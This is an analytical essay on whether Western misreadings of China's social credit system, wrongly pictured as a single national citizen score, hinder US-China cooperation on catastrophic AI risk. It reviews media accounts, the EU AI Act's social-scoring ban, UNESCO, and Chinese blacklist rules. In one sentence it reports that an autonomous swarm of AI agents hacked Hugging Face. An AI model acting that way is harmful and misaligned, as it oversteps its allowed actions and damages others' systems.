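# How misperceptions of rivals' AI governance affect international safety cooperation

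## The claim that misread governance blocks AI safety cooperation

China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, compliance records and local schemes that the authorities use to try to make people, companies and government agencies obey laws and honour contracts. Many Western accounts instead describe a single score for every citizen that rises and falls with behaviour. Researchers who study the system find no such national score, and much of what they document concerns companies. This misreading matters for AI because a government that believes its rival scores its whole population by computer may also assume that the rival will refuse limits on AI or break them. Any serious agreement on the dangers of the most capable AI systems would need both the United States and China.

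### The argument of 2020

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a general version of this concern. It was written by five researchers from Cambridge and Chinese institutions including Peking University, and draws on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. The paper attributes mistrust between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other partly to political tension, which feeds talk of an AI "race", and partly to a belief that Eastern and Western philosophical traditions leave the two sides with irreconcilable values on matters such as data privacy.

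They dispute that belief. They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust relative to fundamental disagreements, but they don't claim that misunderstandings matter more. They expect deep differences to remain over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and over how closely the civil, private and military sectors work together. Correcting misunderstandings first would at least show where those differences lie.

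Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave China's social credit system as an example of misread governance. Western journalists and scholars had presented it as Orwellian control and as the mark of a government with profoundly different values. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues cited scholars who had found that the system was not designed as a single platform to rate all 1.4 billion citizens. It was a web of separate platforms with latitude for different interpretations, and many of its measures targeted problems such as fraud and corruption in local government. Others they cited had noted that blacklists and widespread surveillance also exist in democracies such as the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought there were likely to be genuine reasons for concern about the system, but argued that understanding it better would make dialogue on ethics and governance more constructive. That is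 a much weaker claim than saying that the misreading has stopped anyone from signing an AI agreement.

Both sides misread each other. Western observers tend to assume that China is lax about data privacy, although its Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing privacy standards. Chinese observers tend to treat the United States as representative of the whole West, so they miss how much American and European privacy rules differ. Several Chinese scholars at the workshop raised this misperception themselves.

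The 2020 paper attributes some of the misreading to language. Chinese researchers usually know English, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng pointed out in 2017, while English-speaking researchers are much less likely to have access to Chinese work. A book on AI strategy from the Chinese technology company Tencent, with deep analysis of ethics and governance, got relatively little coverage in English. Translation can also go wrong. In some English versions of China's 2017 national AI plan, the country was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took this to mean that China would dominate the industry, and told an audience that the Chinese government had said so. *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott's magazine article about the paper, quotes the reply of Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat,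 that China wanted to be a global centre, not "the" only one. Chinese has no word for "the", so the text alone hardly settles which reading is right, and Fu had reason to prefer the gentler one.

Language barriers do not seem to fully explain why each side misreads the other. If Chinese scholars can read the English material and some still treat America as if it were the whole West, then better access to texts through translation will correct only some of the errors.

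"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" argues that cooperation can survive real differences in values, for two reasons. First, states don't need common rules for every use of AI. Cultures may weigh the trade-offs in healthcare differently and regulate accordingly, whereas automated targeting in war is a stronger candidate for an international standard. Second, people can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about why it is right, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". The paper gives the example of human rights, where Western philosophers and Buddhists seem to arrive at the same norms even though they give the human agent a very different place in the cosmos. One critic of this approach objected that such norms may be too thin to have any content. The paper responds that a norm supported by several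 philosophies should be more robust than one supported by a single philosophy. It adds that safety may be an easier place to start than most, because people in every culture want it.

The paper proposes academic remedies: joint research projects, good translations of key documents, big AI conferences that alternate between continents, and exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs. The hope is that an international community of experts will carry a shared understanding into government, as arms-control experts did during the Cold War. But powerful states and companies may have little incentive to cooperate, and the paper leaves most of the analysis of power to later research. It notes that by 2018, after a campaign by experts in many countries, 28 states supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and France opposed one, and it is hard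 to attribute their opposition to mistranslation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues collect examples of misunderstanding and argue, mostly convincingly, that each one qualifies. They don't estimate how much mistrust these misunderstandings cause, or how much would remain if everyone were well informed. Both estimates are needed to say what share of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding. The paper also covers more than large-scale danger. Most of the discussion concerns privacy, ethical principles and standards, and more powerful future systems come up only near the end.

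### What counts as a misperception

A misperception is a belief about a rival that the available evidence contradicts, such as a legislator's belief that Beijing assigns every citizen one national score. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which involves no mistake. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the state of Chinese AI capabilities among its open questions, and an official who can't answer that question is uncertain. People can also disagree over values without misperceiving anything. A Chinese blacklist is an official list of people or firms found to have broken a given rule, and it brings set penalties. Two people may know exactly how it works and still disagree over whether a state should punish anyone that way. Better information would help the legislator but do little to resolve that disagreement.

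An unflattering belief about a rival can be true. For example, Chinese officials who think that some American AI leaders want to hold China back are right. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the United States to slow China's progress. He also called for cooperation with China on safety in the same essay.

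Scholars of conflict use "misperception" in other ways. The political scientist Robert Jervis uses it broadly in *War and Misperception* (1988), for inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024), reserve it for imperfect observation of what a rival does. In their example, Sparta misperceives Athens when a low-level Athenian commander acts more aggressively than Athens' leaders wanted. They call uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities "mistrust". A belief in the citizen score is a belief about what kind of state China is, so in their terms it bears on mistrust, and their findings about misperception don't automatically apply.

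Jervis also points out that a perception can be judged by what later proved true or by what was reasonable to infer at the time, and these standards often lead to different judgments. Asking whether the available evidence contradicts a perception is closer to the second standard. The citizen score is a fairly easy case under this test, because anyone who reads Chinese can check the rules. Intentions are much harder to judge, and Jervis thinks it may be impossible to establish what a state intended even after the fact, with all the records open.

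### What the two governments would be agreeing about

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from advanced AI, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes a 2026 international report on AI safety as defining loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 they include Anthropic's Mythos, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is close behind. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face, which made the dangers less abstract.

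China and the United States both acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the British government published. They and more than two dozen other participants also accepted that national approaches to the risk may differ, which is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had recommended.

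Declarations are easy to make, but a binding agreement would raise the question of verification, or how one party can check that another is keeping its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example that states might agree to release powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security. Each state would then want to know that the other had really done the evaluations, and neither would want to reveal its secrets in the process. An inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). Even an inspector with a perfectly accurate picture of Chinese or American government would face this uncertainty, so reducing prejudice through cultural exchange would not remove it.

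### From a false belief to a failed agreement

A misreading of social credit can block cooperation on AI only if five things happen, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A false portrayal spreads. Texts can settle this. One compares what journalists, politicians and lawmakers wrote with Chinese laws and official documents, and with what fieldwork and surveys in China have found.
2. Policymakers believe it. This is much harder to show. Jervis warns that researchers have to separate a leader's true beliefs from the ones he merely wants others to think he holds, and that some leaders develop their beliefs to fit what they have already done. Interviews, private papers and surveys of officials all help. So may content analysis, the systematic coding of documents, which two groups of scholars described in Jervis's earlier article *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) applied to government papers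 from the six weeks before the First World War. A speech that mentions citizen scores proves only that the speaker found the story useful.
3. They infer from it how the rival will govern AI. Comparing the two countries' AI rules shows whether such an inference would be wrong. To find out whether anyone draws it, one needs officials' own reasoning, or experiments that vary what participants hear about a rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues distinguish misunderstandings about AI itself from misunderstandings about the wider society. The mistranslated AI plan belongs with the former and needs no such inference. Social credit mostly does.
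4. The inference changes their policy. Formal models can show when a belief about a rival is able to alter a state's choice at all; a government that would race whatever its rival did will not change course because someone corrects its picture of that rival. Experiments and historical cases show how often beliefs matter in practice.
5. The policy changes whether the governments reach an agreement, or keep it. The evidence lies in the diplomatic record and in work on verification.

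If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole chain would hold about 17 percent of the time. The 70 percent is only illustrative, and a weak chain for social credit would not refute the broader thesis, since other misreadings could harm cooperation in fewer steps. The last step already looks doubtful in its strongest form. Western articles were likening social credit to Big Brother by 2016, yet China and the United States both later joined the Bletchley Declaration. Ding (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, notes that China also co-sponsored an American-led United Nations resolution on AI in 2024. Neither text requires much of the countries that backed it, so misreadings may do damage only when commitments are more demanding. Some measures may not need much trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher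 at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the AI incident alerts Washington proposed in September 2026 would not require the two sides to trust each other first.

Even if all five steps held, the misperception could be a symptom rather than a cause. Jervis asks whether the errors before both world wars mattered. He argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier, but war would still have come because neither side would make the concessions that peace required. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, adds that the same underlying forces may produce both a misperception and a first strike, in which case blaming the misperception is a mistake. Similarly, competition over chips, markets and military power might lead American politicians to repeat the citizen-score story and, separately, to refuse an agreement.

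Ó hÉigeartaigh told Gabbott he was concerned that people use the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving faster than would be ideal. According to Gabbott, he also thinks many technologists deliberately amplify talk of a race. If he is right, correcting misperceptions of China's AI governance would remove a pretext for moving faster but not the motive. It is unclear whether officials with an accurate picture of how China governs AI would sign agreements they now refuse, if the rival and the interests at stake stayed the same.

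## How Western media, politicians and lawmakers described social credit

The idea that China scores every citizen was circulating in English by May 2015, about a year after the Chinese government published its plan for a social credit system. *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015), a post that month on the community weblog MetaFilter, quoted an account in which each of 1.3 billion people would get a score based on things like their finances, criminal record and social media activity, and every adult would have a credit code as well as an identity card from 2020.

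That October, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a more detailed version, Jay Stanley's *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans* (2015). Stanley wrote that everybody had a score between 350 and 950, linked to their identity card, and that the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent ran the system. He also wrote that posting political opinions without permission, or having friends who did, lowered the score, and that the government would make the system compulsory by 2020. The Week's *China's tyrannical new 'credit score' is a warning to America* repeated some of these claims, citing Stanley, and Techdirt's *China Looks To Quell Dissent With 'Citizen Scores'* said that the government had "mandated a rating system".

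Stanley had relied heavily on a single commentary. Three days later, he added a note acknowledging that people were questioning his source and that he wished he had been more explicit that he couldn't vouch for it. He still thought the Chinese schemes sounded "plenty bad".

He was also writing mainly about America. He argued that the Soviet Union had made it easy to call surveillance un-American during the Cold War, and that privacy campaigners had since lost that example. He hoped the Chinese system would become "household knowledge" and replace the Soviet one.

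The writer Rachel Botsman gave the story its best-known form in an October 2017 article for Wired UK, which VRROOM reposted as *In China, Big Brother Has Big Plans To Rate Citizens*. She called the rating a "Citizen Score" and the method "gamified obedience". In places she was more careful than Stanley, saying that taking part was still voluntary and that nothing yet suggested private companies would run the government's own system. But she also wrote that taking part would be mandatory by 2020, and that the state would rate and rank every citizen and company.

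By then many outlets were describing social credit this way. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, lists 2016 headlines from The Economist, including "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State". Wired's American edition ran Hvistendahl's *Inside China's Vast New Experiment in Social Ranking* (2017) as a cover story. In Germany, according to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a political foundation, the Frankfurter Allgemeine called the project the greatest attempt at digital social control of all time. Writers also compared the system to *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology gone wrong, in one episode of which people rate each other after every encounter. Kobie (2019) discussed these comparisons in *The complicated truth about China's social credit system*, written for Wired UK, the magazine that had published Botsman. She wrote that it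 wasn't as simple as everyone getting a score, and that the reality was "in some ways, worse".

In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence (2018) said in *On the Administration's Policy toward China* that by 2020 China's rulers aimed to build "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", which he called the "Social Credit Score". He then quoted an official Chinese line that Botsman had also used, about "making it hard for the discredited to take a single step".

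That passage takes up two sentences of a long speech. Pence also complained about the trade deficit, stolen military blueprints, Chinese ships in disputed waters and the imprisonment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. His case against Beijing did not depend on social credit, so the speech is weak evidence that belief in a citizen score shaped American policy. He mentioned artificial intelligence as one of the industries China wanted to control and did not link it to social credit.

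### Where the accounts went wrong

The scale from 350 to 950 belonged to Sesame Credit, which Stanley mistook for a state score that measured the whole population. It was a private product of Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, and customers signed up for it. According to Botsman, a score of 600 let them borrow up to 5,000 yuan to spend on Alibaba's sites, 650 let them rent a car without a deposit, and 700 let them apply to visit Singapore with less paperwork. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law, told her that Sesame Credit was best understood as a kind of loyalty scheme.

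The mistake was partly understandable, because the government had licensed eight companies to develop scoring systems and outsiders couldn't check Ant's secret formula. But the central bank eventually refused Ant a credit licence, as Brussee points out in *China's social credit score*. Even then, the boundary between company and state remained a little unclear. Lemert and Runde (2021) relayed reports in Lawfare that Ant was negotiating with state-owned firms over a new credit-scoring company.

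The claim that a friend's posts could lower your score persisted, although later writers hedged it more. In 2015 Stanley stated as fact that a friend's political posts would hurt your score. In 2017 Botsman reported Alibaba's denial that negative posts counted at all and noted that nobody could verify it, but still warned that a friend's negative comment would lower your score. In 2018 *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone*, an article in The Atlantic, said only that the government would be technically capable of this and that it was "possible".

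Western accounts also treated local experiments as national policy. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, graded its residents from A to D. A press report that the MCLC mailing list reposted as *Social credit system relies on big data* describes how a national honour such as "model worker" earned 100 points, while people with a D could not get official support or jobs. Residents objected that citizens should be grading officials, and Song writes in *The West May Be Wrong About China's Social Credit System* that the backlash forced the county mayor to apologise and revise the scheme. Song counted over two dozen local pilots, each with its own grading system.

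The third error was to treat a plan as a working system. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its planning outline covering the years to 2020, and 2020 became the date when scores would supposedly become compulsory. Botsman wrote that the outline contained "a radical idea", then expressed that idea in a question of her own, asking what would happen if there were a national trust score. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, says in *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) that neither the outline nor any other high-level legal document on social credit mentions a social credit score. That may be slightly too strong, because Brussee found that in late 2016 the State Council did speak of exploring a "personal integrity score management system", though this was still far from running one.

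Finally, some Western coverage misdescribed China's blacklists. Botsman reported, apparently correctly, that China's Supreme People's Court had announced 6.15 million flight bans over four years. But she also told readers that the penalties in a 2016 policy on punishing "persons subject to enforcement", meaning people who had not complied with court judgments, would fall on "people with low ratings". The policy did not involve ratings. As Daum explains, the bans on air tickets and other expensive purchases belong almost entirely to the courts' list of people who refuse to obey a valid judgment, and a person is either on that list or not. Scientific American's *What China's Frightening Digital Strategy Portends for America's Future* went further, describing a system in which people could lose access to everything from benefits to public transport for everyday dishonesty.

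Many stories also claimed that the score drew on facial recognition cameras and clever algorithms, an error that matters more for AI than the others. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of the social effects of AI, found that the data the system evaluated included neither AI nor facial recognition. Brussee calls social credit "lowly digitalized". If the system uses little AI, it is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat AI in general.

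### How common the picture was, and whether it persists

*Global AI Ethics* says that news articles with these claims appeared almost every day, and *The Global Age of Algorithm* says that most major Western outlets warned of an Orwellian dystopia. Neither claim seems to rest on a count. Researchers have done large quantitative studies of how American newspapers and Twitter users write about Chinese or Asian technology as a whole, but there doesn't seem to be a strong content analysis of Western coverage of social credit. Such an analysis would need a defined sample and a coding scheme that separates "every citizen has a score" from more accurate descriptions. The examples here show that prominent outlets printed the errors, but not what share of coverage contained them.

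Chinese coverage of social credit has been measured better than Western coverage. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* summarises an analysis of 650 Chinese state media reports, of which only 2.8 percent portrayed the system negatively. Chinese readers were therefore also getting a slanted picture, but one in the system's favour. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, tested both Western and Chinese framings on 1,600 people, all of them in China.

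The evidence that Western legislators believed the story is anecdotal. Brussee quotes lines from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, without saying which came from where. One reads, "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education," but 950 was the highest possible score on Sesame Credit's scale. He adds that even governments that understand the system's complexity worry about what scoring could become.

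There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. One article, the Independent Media Institute's *Alongside China's, Which Social Credit Systems Are Developing* (2025), still presents the Chinese system as a centralised counterpart to the personal scores that American companies compile. The score also persists as a joke. Diggit Magazine's *Good Job, +15 Points* describes an internet meme in which people lose points for their opinions on Taiwan. No poll seems to separate people who share the joke without believing in the score from people who believe in it without having read anything about China. There also seems to be no recent survey of what legislators think.

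### The ban in the EU AI Act

European law offers firmer evidence of influence, though that evidence is complicated. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans social scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists two conditions for the ban to apply. An AI system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to worse treatment, either in a setting unrelated to where the data came from or out of proportion to what the person did. The ban has applied since February 2025, and regulators have not announced any enforcement.

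The Act never mentions China, so the evidence that China inspired its ban on social scoring is circumstantial. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered only scoring of people's "trustworthiness" by or for public authorities, which fairly describes what Europeans thought Beijing was doing. A study for the European Parliament mentioned China's "social credit score system" in discussing mass surveillance, and the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, cited Chinese practice when it asked for a stronger ban. Journalists made the connection too. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* reported that the draft would prohibit AI in "social credit scoring", a phrase that merges the European term with the Chinese one.

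By the time the law passed in 2024, legislators had dropped "trustworthiness" and extended the ban to private companies. They may have realised that the Chinese system they feared didn't exist, or noticed how much scoring went on in Europe. The Commission's guidelines, announced in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), cite European cases. Dutch authorities had used automated risk profiles against families claiming childcare benefits, with disastrous results for some. The guidelines also discuss SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, to explain what counts as evaluating a person.

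One example in the guidelines describes a hypothetical government that uses AI to rate its citizens on their social interactions, online activities, purchases and promptness in paying bills. Low scorers may lose access to public services, or face limits on jobs, housing and travel. All these details appear in Botsman's 2017 article, though the drafters could have found them elsewhere, since this description of social credit was widespread by then.

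China's example probably helped put social scoring on the list of banned practices and shaped the wording of the first draft. It accounts for much less of the final law, which applies to many practices within Europe. The ban also wouldn't cover most of the real Chinese system, because it protects only natural persons, and much of social credit records and rates companies' compliance with regulation. A court's list of people who ignore judgments would presumably fall outside the ban too, unless an AI system decided who went on it.

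### China and the UNESCO recommendation

In November 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) called it historic. The text says that nobody should use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* confirms that all 193 member states, including China, backed it. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

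This clause is more clearly connected to China than the European one. A group of experts prepared the draft, and according to Kaushik (2021), a committee of specialists chosen by the member states then revised it. Germany and Italy proposed the language on social scoring with China in mind. UNESCO was more diplomatic in public. Its spokeswoman Gabriela Ramos explained the ban in the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* without naming any country.

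According to Trivium China's *Isn't it AIronic* (2021), English-language media scoffed when China signed the UN pledge to ban social scoring. Politico's headline, repeated in Monitaur's summary of the story, *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), treated the signature as a contradiction. Brussee thinks it must have been "a real headscratcher" for people who believed the score existed. The apparent contradiction mostly disappears if Beijing doesn't regard blacklists and compliance files as social scoring.

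Anyone who thinks that China runs a national citizen score will conclude that it signed a promise it was openly breaking, and will give less weight to its signature on the next AI agreement. However, the same clause also covers mass surveillance, and the suspicion that China is breaking that part is much better founded. Brussee himself stresses that China's surveillance apparatus is real. A well-informed diplomat might therefore trust the signature about as little as a misinformed one. The text was also non-binding, so China gave up very little by signing it.

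### Daum's objection, and the case for the early alarm

In *Untrustworthy*, Daum objects to exaggerated accounts of social credit mainly because of how they affect the people who believe them. Debates about technology usually treat China as one extreme, so overstating what it does makes anything milder seem more acceptable. Citizens who picture tyranny as an all-seeing algorithm may not notice quieter kinds of control by their own governments and companies. He also thinks the exaggeration draws attention away from real abuses in China, such as those in Xinjiang, and from the question of whether the laws that social credit enforces are just. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Social Credit in China* expands on this last point, arguing that a tool that "merely" makes people obey the law is dangerous where the law lets police arrest someone for protesting about working conditions.

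The argument is plausible, but Daum doesn't test its psychological claim, and several of the texts above are evidence against it. Stanley used the Chinese score to attack American surveillance, and so did the Independent Media Institute ten years later. According to ChinaTalk, a Dutch site about China, opponents of intrusive data laws regularly cite social credit as an example of the society they don't want. The European ban probably began with an exaggerated picture of China and ended up covering European welfare offices and insurers. The exaggeration may make some people complacent and others vigilant, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

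People who warned in 2016 that social credit might grow into a national score were drawing a reasonable inference from what officials had said. The 2014 outline aimed to raise the "honest mentality" of the whole society, and official documents spoke of leaving the discredited unable to take a step. Suining had already deducted points for unauthorised petitions to higher authorities. The head of Sesame Credit said that untrustworthy people shouldn't be able to rent a car, borrow money or even find a job. According to Song, some schools and universities turned away students because their parents were on the national blacklist. By Brussee's account, the central authorities ruled only in 2019 that scores could not be used to penalise citizens.

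That defence applies only to forecasts, so it doesn't cover Stanley's statement that everybody already had a score, which was false when he made it. The defence also gets weaker with every year after 2019. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from MERICS, the German research institute where Brussee worked, says there will not be a unified score for individual behaviour. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice still worries that the separate schemes could merge, which nobody can rule out.

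## What Chinese laws and official documents say social credit is

China still has no national law on social credit. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main planning agency, and the People's Bank of China, the central bank, published a draft in November 2022. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a web page that tracks the bill, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the national legislature's work plan for the year, does not include social credit. As amended in April, the plan lists 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions, 19 due for a first reading and a long reserve list. It also allows for other laws that the Communist Party leadership decides it needs.

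China has no national social credit law, so ministries run the system through plans, guidelines and official lists, and provinces and cities pass their own laws. *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), the social credit regulation issued by the Standing Committee of the Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress in Liaoning province, is one of the newest. It defines "social credit" as a person's or organisation's good faith in social and economic life, meaning whether they meet their legal duties and keep their agreements. Government agencies and courts produce "public credit information" in the course of their work, while credit-rating firms, trade associations and chambers of commerce gather "market credit information". These definitions don't require a score, but they are very broad because they cover every legal duty.

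### From rural loans to law enforcement

MERICS traces social credit to the early 1990s, when China started to develop personal credit ratings to make lending easier, especially in the countryside, where many people and small firms had no documented financial history. A group of government bodies drafted the first blueprints for a wider system in 2007. From about 2011 the aims grew to cover food safety scandals, pollution, labour abuses, stolen intellectual property and corruption. Brussee's *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* explains that officials thought one tool could help with all of these because they shared a problem. China already had laws against them but enforced them weakly, and an offender who got caught could move to the next province and start again. Shared records and nationwide blacklists would make that harder.

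The State Council's 2014 outline set out a social credit programme for the years to 2020. Ministries and provinces responded by issuing many rules, and the yearly number peaked in 2019. MERICS counted 47 institutions involved in the system, some with conflicting aims. By 2020, China had what MERICS calls a "system of systems" rather than a single system.

The central government had meanwhile begun to worry that officials were using the idea of credit too loosely. In December 2020, the State Council issued guidance on improving how the authorities restrain dishonesty, according to China Justice Observer's *State Council Moves to Strengthen Social Credit System* (2021). According to MERICS, guidance from this period limited "severe untrustworthiness" to serious violations of the law that threatened health and safety, disrupted the market or involved a failure to perform national defence duties.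 In January 2021, the legislature revised the Administrative Penalties Law, signalling that people should evaluate any evidence machines collected.

Huld writes in *Building China's Social Credit System* that the 2022 draft law would standardise how officials apply the system and define its main concepts. The draft also had separate rules for financial credit and for everything else, as the journalist Zeyi Yang explained in *China just announced a new social credit law. Here's what it means* (republished by Pearls and Irritations, 2022). *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*, a critique published by 9DASHLINE, found little new in the draft. Its main complaint was that legislators kept ignoring the unpredictable harm caused by public shaming.

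The most authoritative current text is a set of guidelines that the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued in March 2025. According to the State Council, they contain 23 measures. The Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission in Chongqing reproduces the text in *关于转发《中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见》的通知* (2026), a notice forwarding the guidelines to the district's own offices. The guidelines' first sentence calls social credit a basic institution of the market economy. They deal with the government first. An agency that acts in bad faith when seeking investment or charging companies fees, for example, has this entered on its record and can no longer apply for some public funds, pilot projects and awards.

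The guidelines also call for merging public and market credit information. This is a change from 2022, when Yang thought the national government wanted to keep financial and non-financial credit mostly apart. A State Council plan from spring 2026 does the same for companies. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes unified rules for official credit evaluations and the government's aim of combining those evaluations with market assessments so that small firms can borrow more easily. A company's record with its regulators may increasingly affect its loans. People who expected the separate schemes to merge were partly right, although the plan is about companies.

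### Files, lists and punishments

Financial credit records, the oldest part of the system, serve the same purpose as credit reports in other countries. According to Yang, the government had mostly worked out this part by 2022. Financial credit was never completely separate from the rest of the system, though. In August 2022, for example, Liaoning said it was exploring how to reward blood donors through financial credit.

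Compliance files are newer. The authorities have tied each file to a standard identification number for the person, company or organisation, so that agencies in different places can identify the same one. MERICS found that a company's file holds basic facts such as its founding date and legal representative, its permits and penalties, any irregularities, and any entries on blacklists or redlists. Foreign companies registered in China have files on the same terms. MERICS also found that the system adds few new duties except reporting, and mostly tracks whether companies obey existing rules.

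The NDRC's catalogue of public credit information, *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）* (2025), lists 13 kinds of data that agencies may put in a credit record. They include court judgments, administrative records, professional qualifications, performance of contracts, honours and intellectual property. Agencies may add other data only if a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows it. They may collect other information for their own work but may not use it as public credit information.

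The catalogue's 13 kinds of information don't include shopping habits, friendships or political speech, though speech could get in indirectly. If police fined someone for a banned post, the fine would presumably count as an administrative record, so the catalogue protects people much less from the law than from arbitrary record-keeping.

Redlists, the opposite of blacklists, name people and firms with good records. The NDRC's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）* (2025), the national list of punishments for untrustworthy conduct, requires every blacklist of serious offenders to have a basis in law, regulation or central policy. It also requires the agency in charge to publish the criteria for listing, the conditions for removal and how to appeal.

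China issued a separate national list of rewards for good conduct in November 2026. Wei (2026) counts more than 200 rewards in *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署*, a report for the state news agency. Government departments can offer quicker paperwork and fewer inspections, while airlines, banks and internet companies provide easier boarding, financial services and memberships. *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (Yicai, 2026), an editorial in a Chinese business newspaper, says the list covers 25 kinds of recipients, including individuals.

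One of these rewards is extra points or a higher grade in an official credit evaluation. Wei doesn't connect the points with individuals, and the evaluation rules from spring 2026 are for companies, but someone looking for the citizen score could quote that line and sound convincing.

Joint punishment makes blacklisting a serious penalty. In the past, only the agency or court that caught an offender punished him. Under agreements between departments, several agencies now add their own penalties, following the leadership's principle that someone who proves untrustworthy in one place should face restrictions everywhere. If a company is blacklisted for severe untrustworthiness, agencies can also penalize its legal representative and whoever was directly responsible. Joint punishment depends on agencies sharing their records, which they have done badly. MERICS reports that for various sector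 blacklists, only 10 to 25 percent of the records effectively reached the central databases.

The NDRC's list sorts the possible punishments into 14 measures of three types. The first type takes away rights or adds duties, and includes bans on entering an industry, holding certain jobs, buying certain things or leaving the country. The second type withholds advantages, such as subsidies and awards, or brings closer supervision. Banks and other private bodies apply the third type on their own initiative, for example by lending more cautiously.

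Each entry in the list gives the penalised conduct, the legal basis and the authority in charge. For example, an accountant who falsifies the books is barred from working as an accountant, and a celebrity penalised by regulators for endorsing a product in a false advertisement cannot endorse anything for three years. Many countries without a social credit system have similar rules. But the list also covers breaches of the Counter-Espionage Law, and cases where a company causes serious consequences by giving data to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission.

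The limit on punishments has also loosened in one respect. The NDRC's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2021年版）* (2021), an earlier edition, barred agencies from punishing untrustworthy conduct with measures outside the list. In the 2025 edition, that ban applies only to measures that take away rights or add duties, and local authorities may draw up supplementary lists that include milder measures. According to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026), the editions that replaced the 2025 ones in spring 2026 still have 13 kinds of data and 14 punishments.

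"Credit repair" is the official name for getting a bad record removed. Some minor entries lapse automatically after a set time. For others, the person or company has to correct the problem and apply for removal. New rules took effect in April 2026. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, says that a successful application removes the negative record from the public databases. According to the newspaper Yicai, the authorities should then update the company's credit evaluation and lift the related punishments. Yicai also reported in October 2026 that more than 1,000 defaulters had paid about 1.36 billion yuan in back taxes and completed repair, so the prospect of removal seems to bring in some money.

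### A debtor who ignores a judgment

If a court orders a man to pay a supplier 200,000 yuan and he has the money but doesn't pay, the court can declare him a judgment defaulter, which means someone who refuses to comply with a judgment although he is able to. The court bases this decision on the judgment and the evidence about his assets, not on his shopping, friends or opinions.

The court publishes a judgment defaulter's name on its list, and other bodies apply the consequences. The defaulter can't fly, take high-speed trains or send his children to private schools, according to MERICS's *Central Planning Local Experiments* (2017). Legal representatives of blacklisted companies face the same limits. Under the NDRC's list, a defaulter also can't join the civil service, bid for government contracts or set up a financial company. For the business restrictions, the column naming the responsible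 authority specifies that the courts decide and other departments carry out the decision.

The simplest way for a debtor to get off the list is to pay what he owes. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules, the court must delete his entry within three working days after he has met his obligation. If he never pays, he may stay on the list indefinitely.

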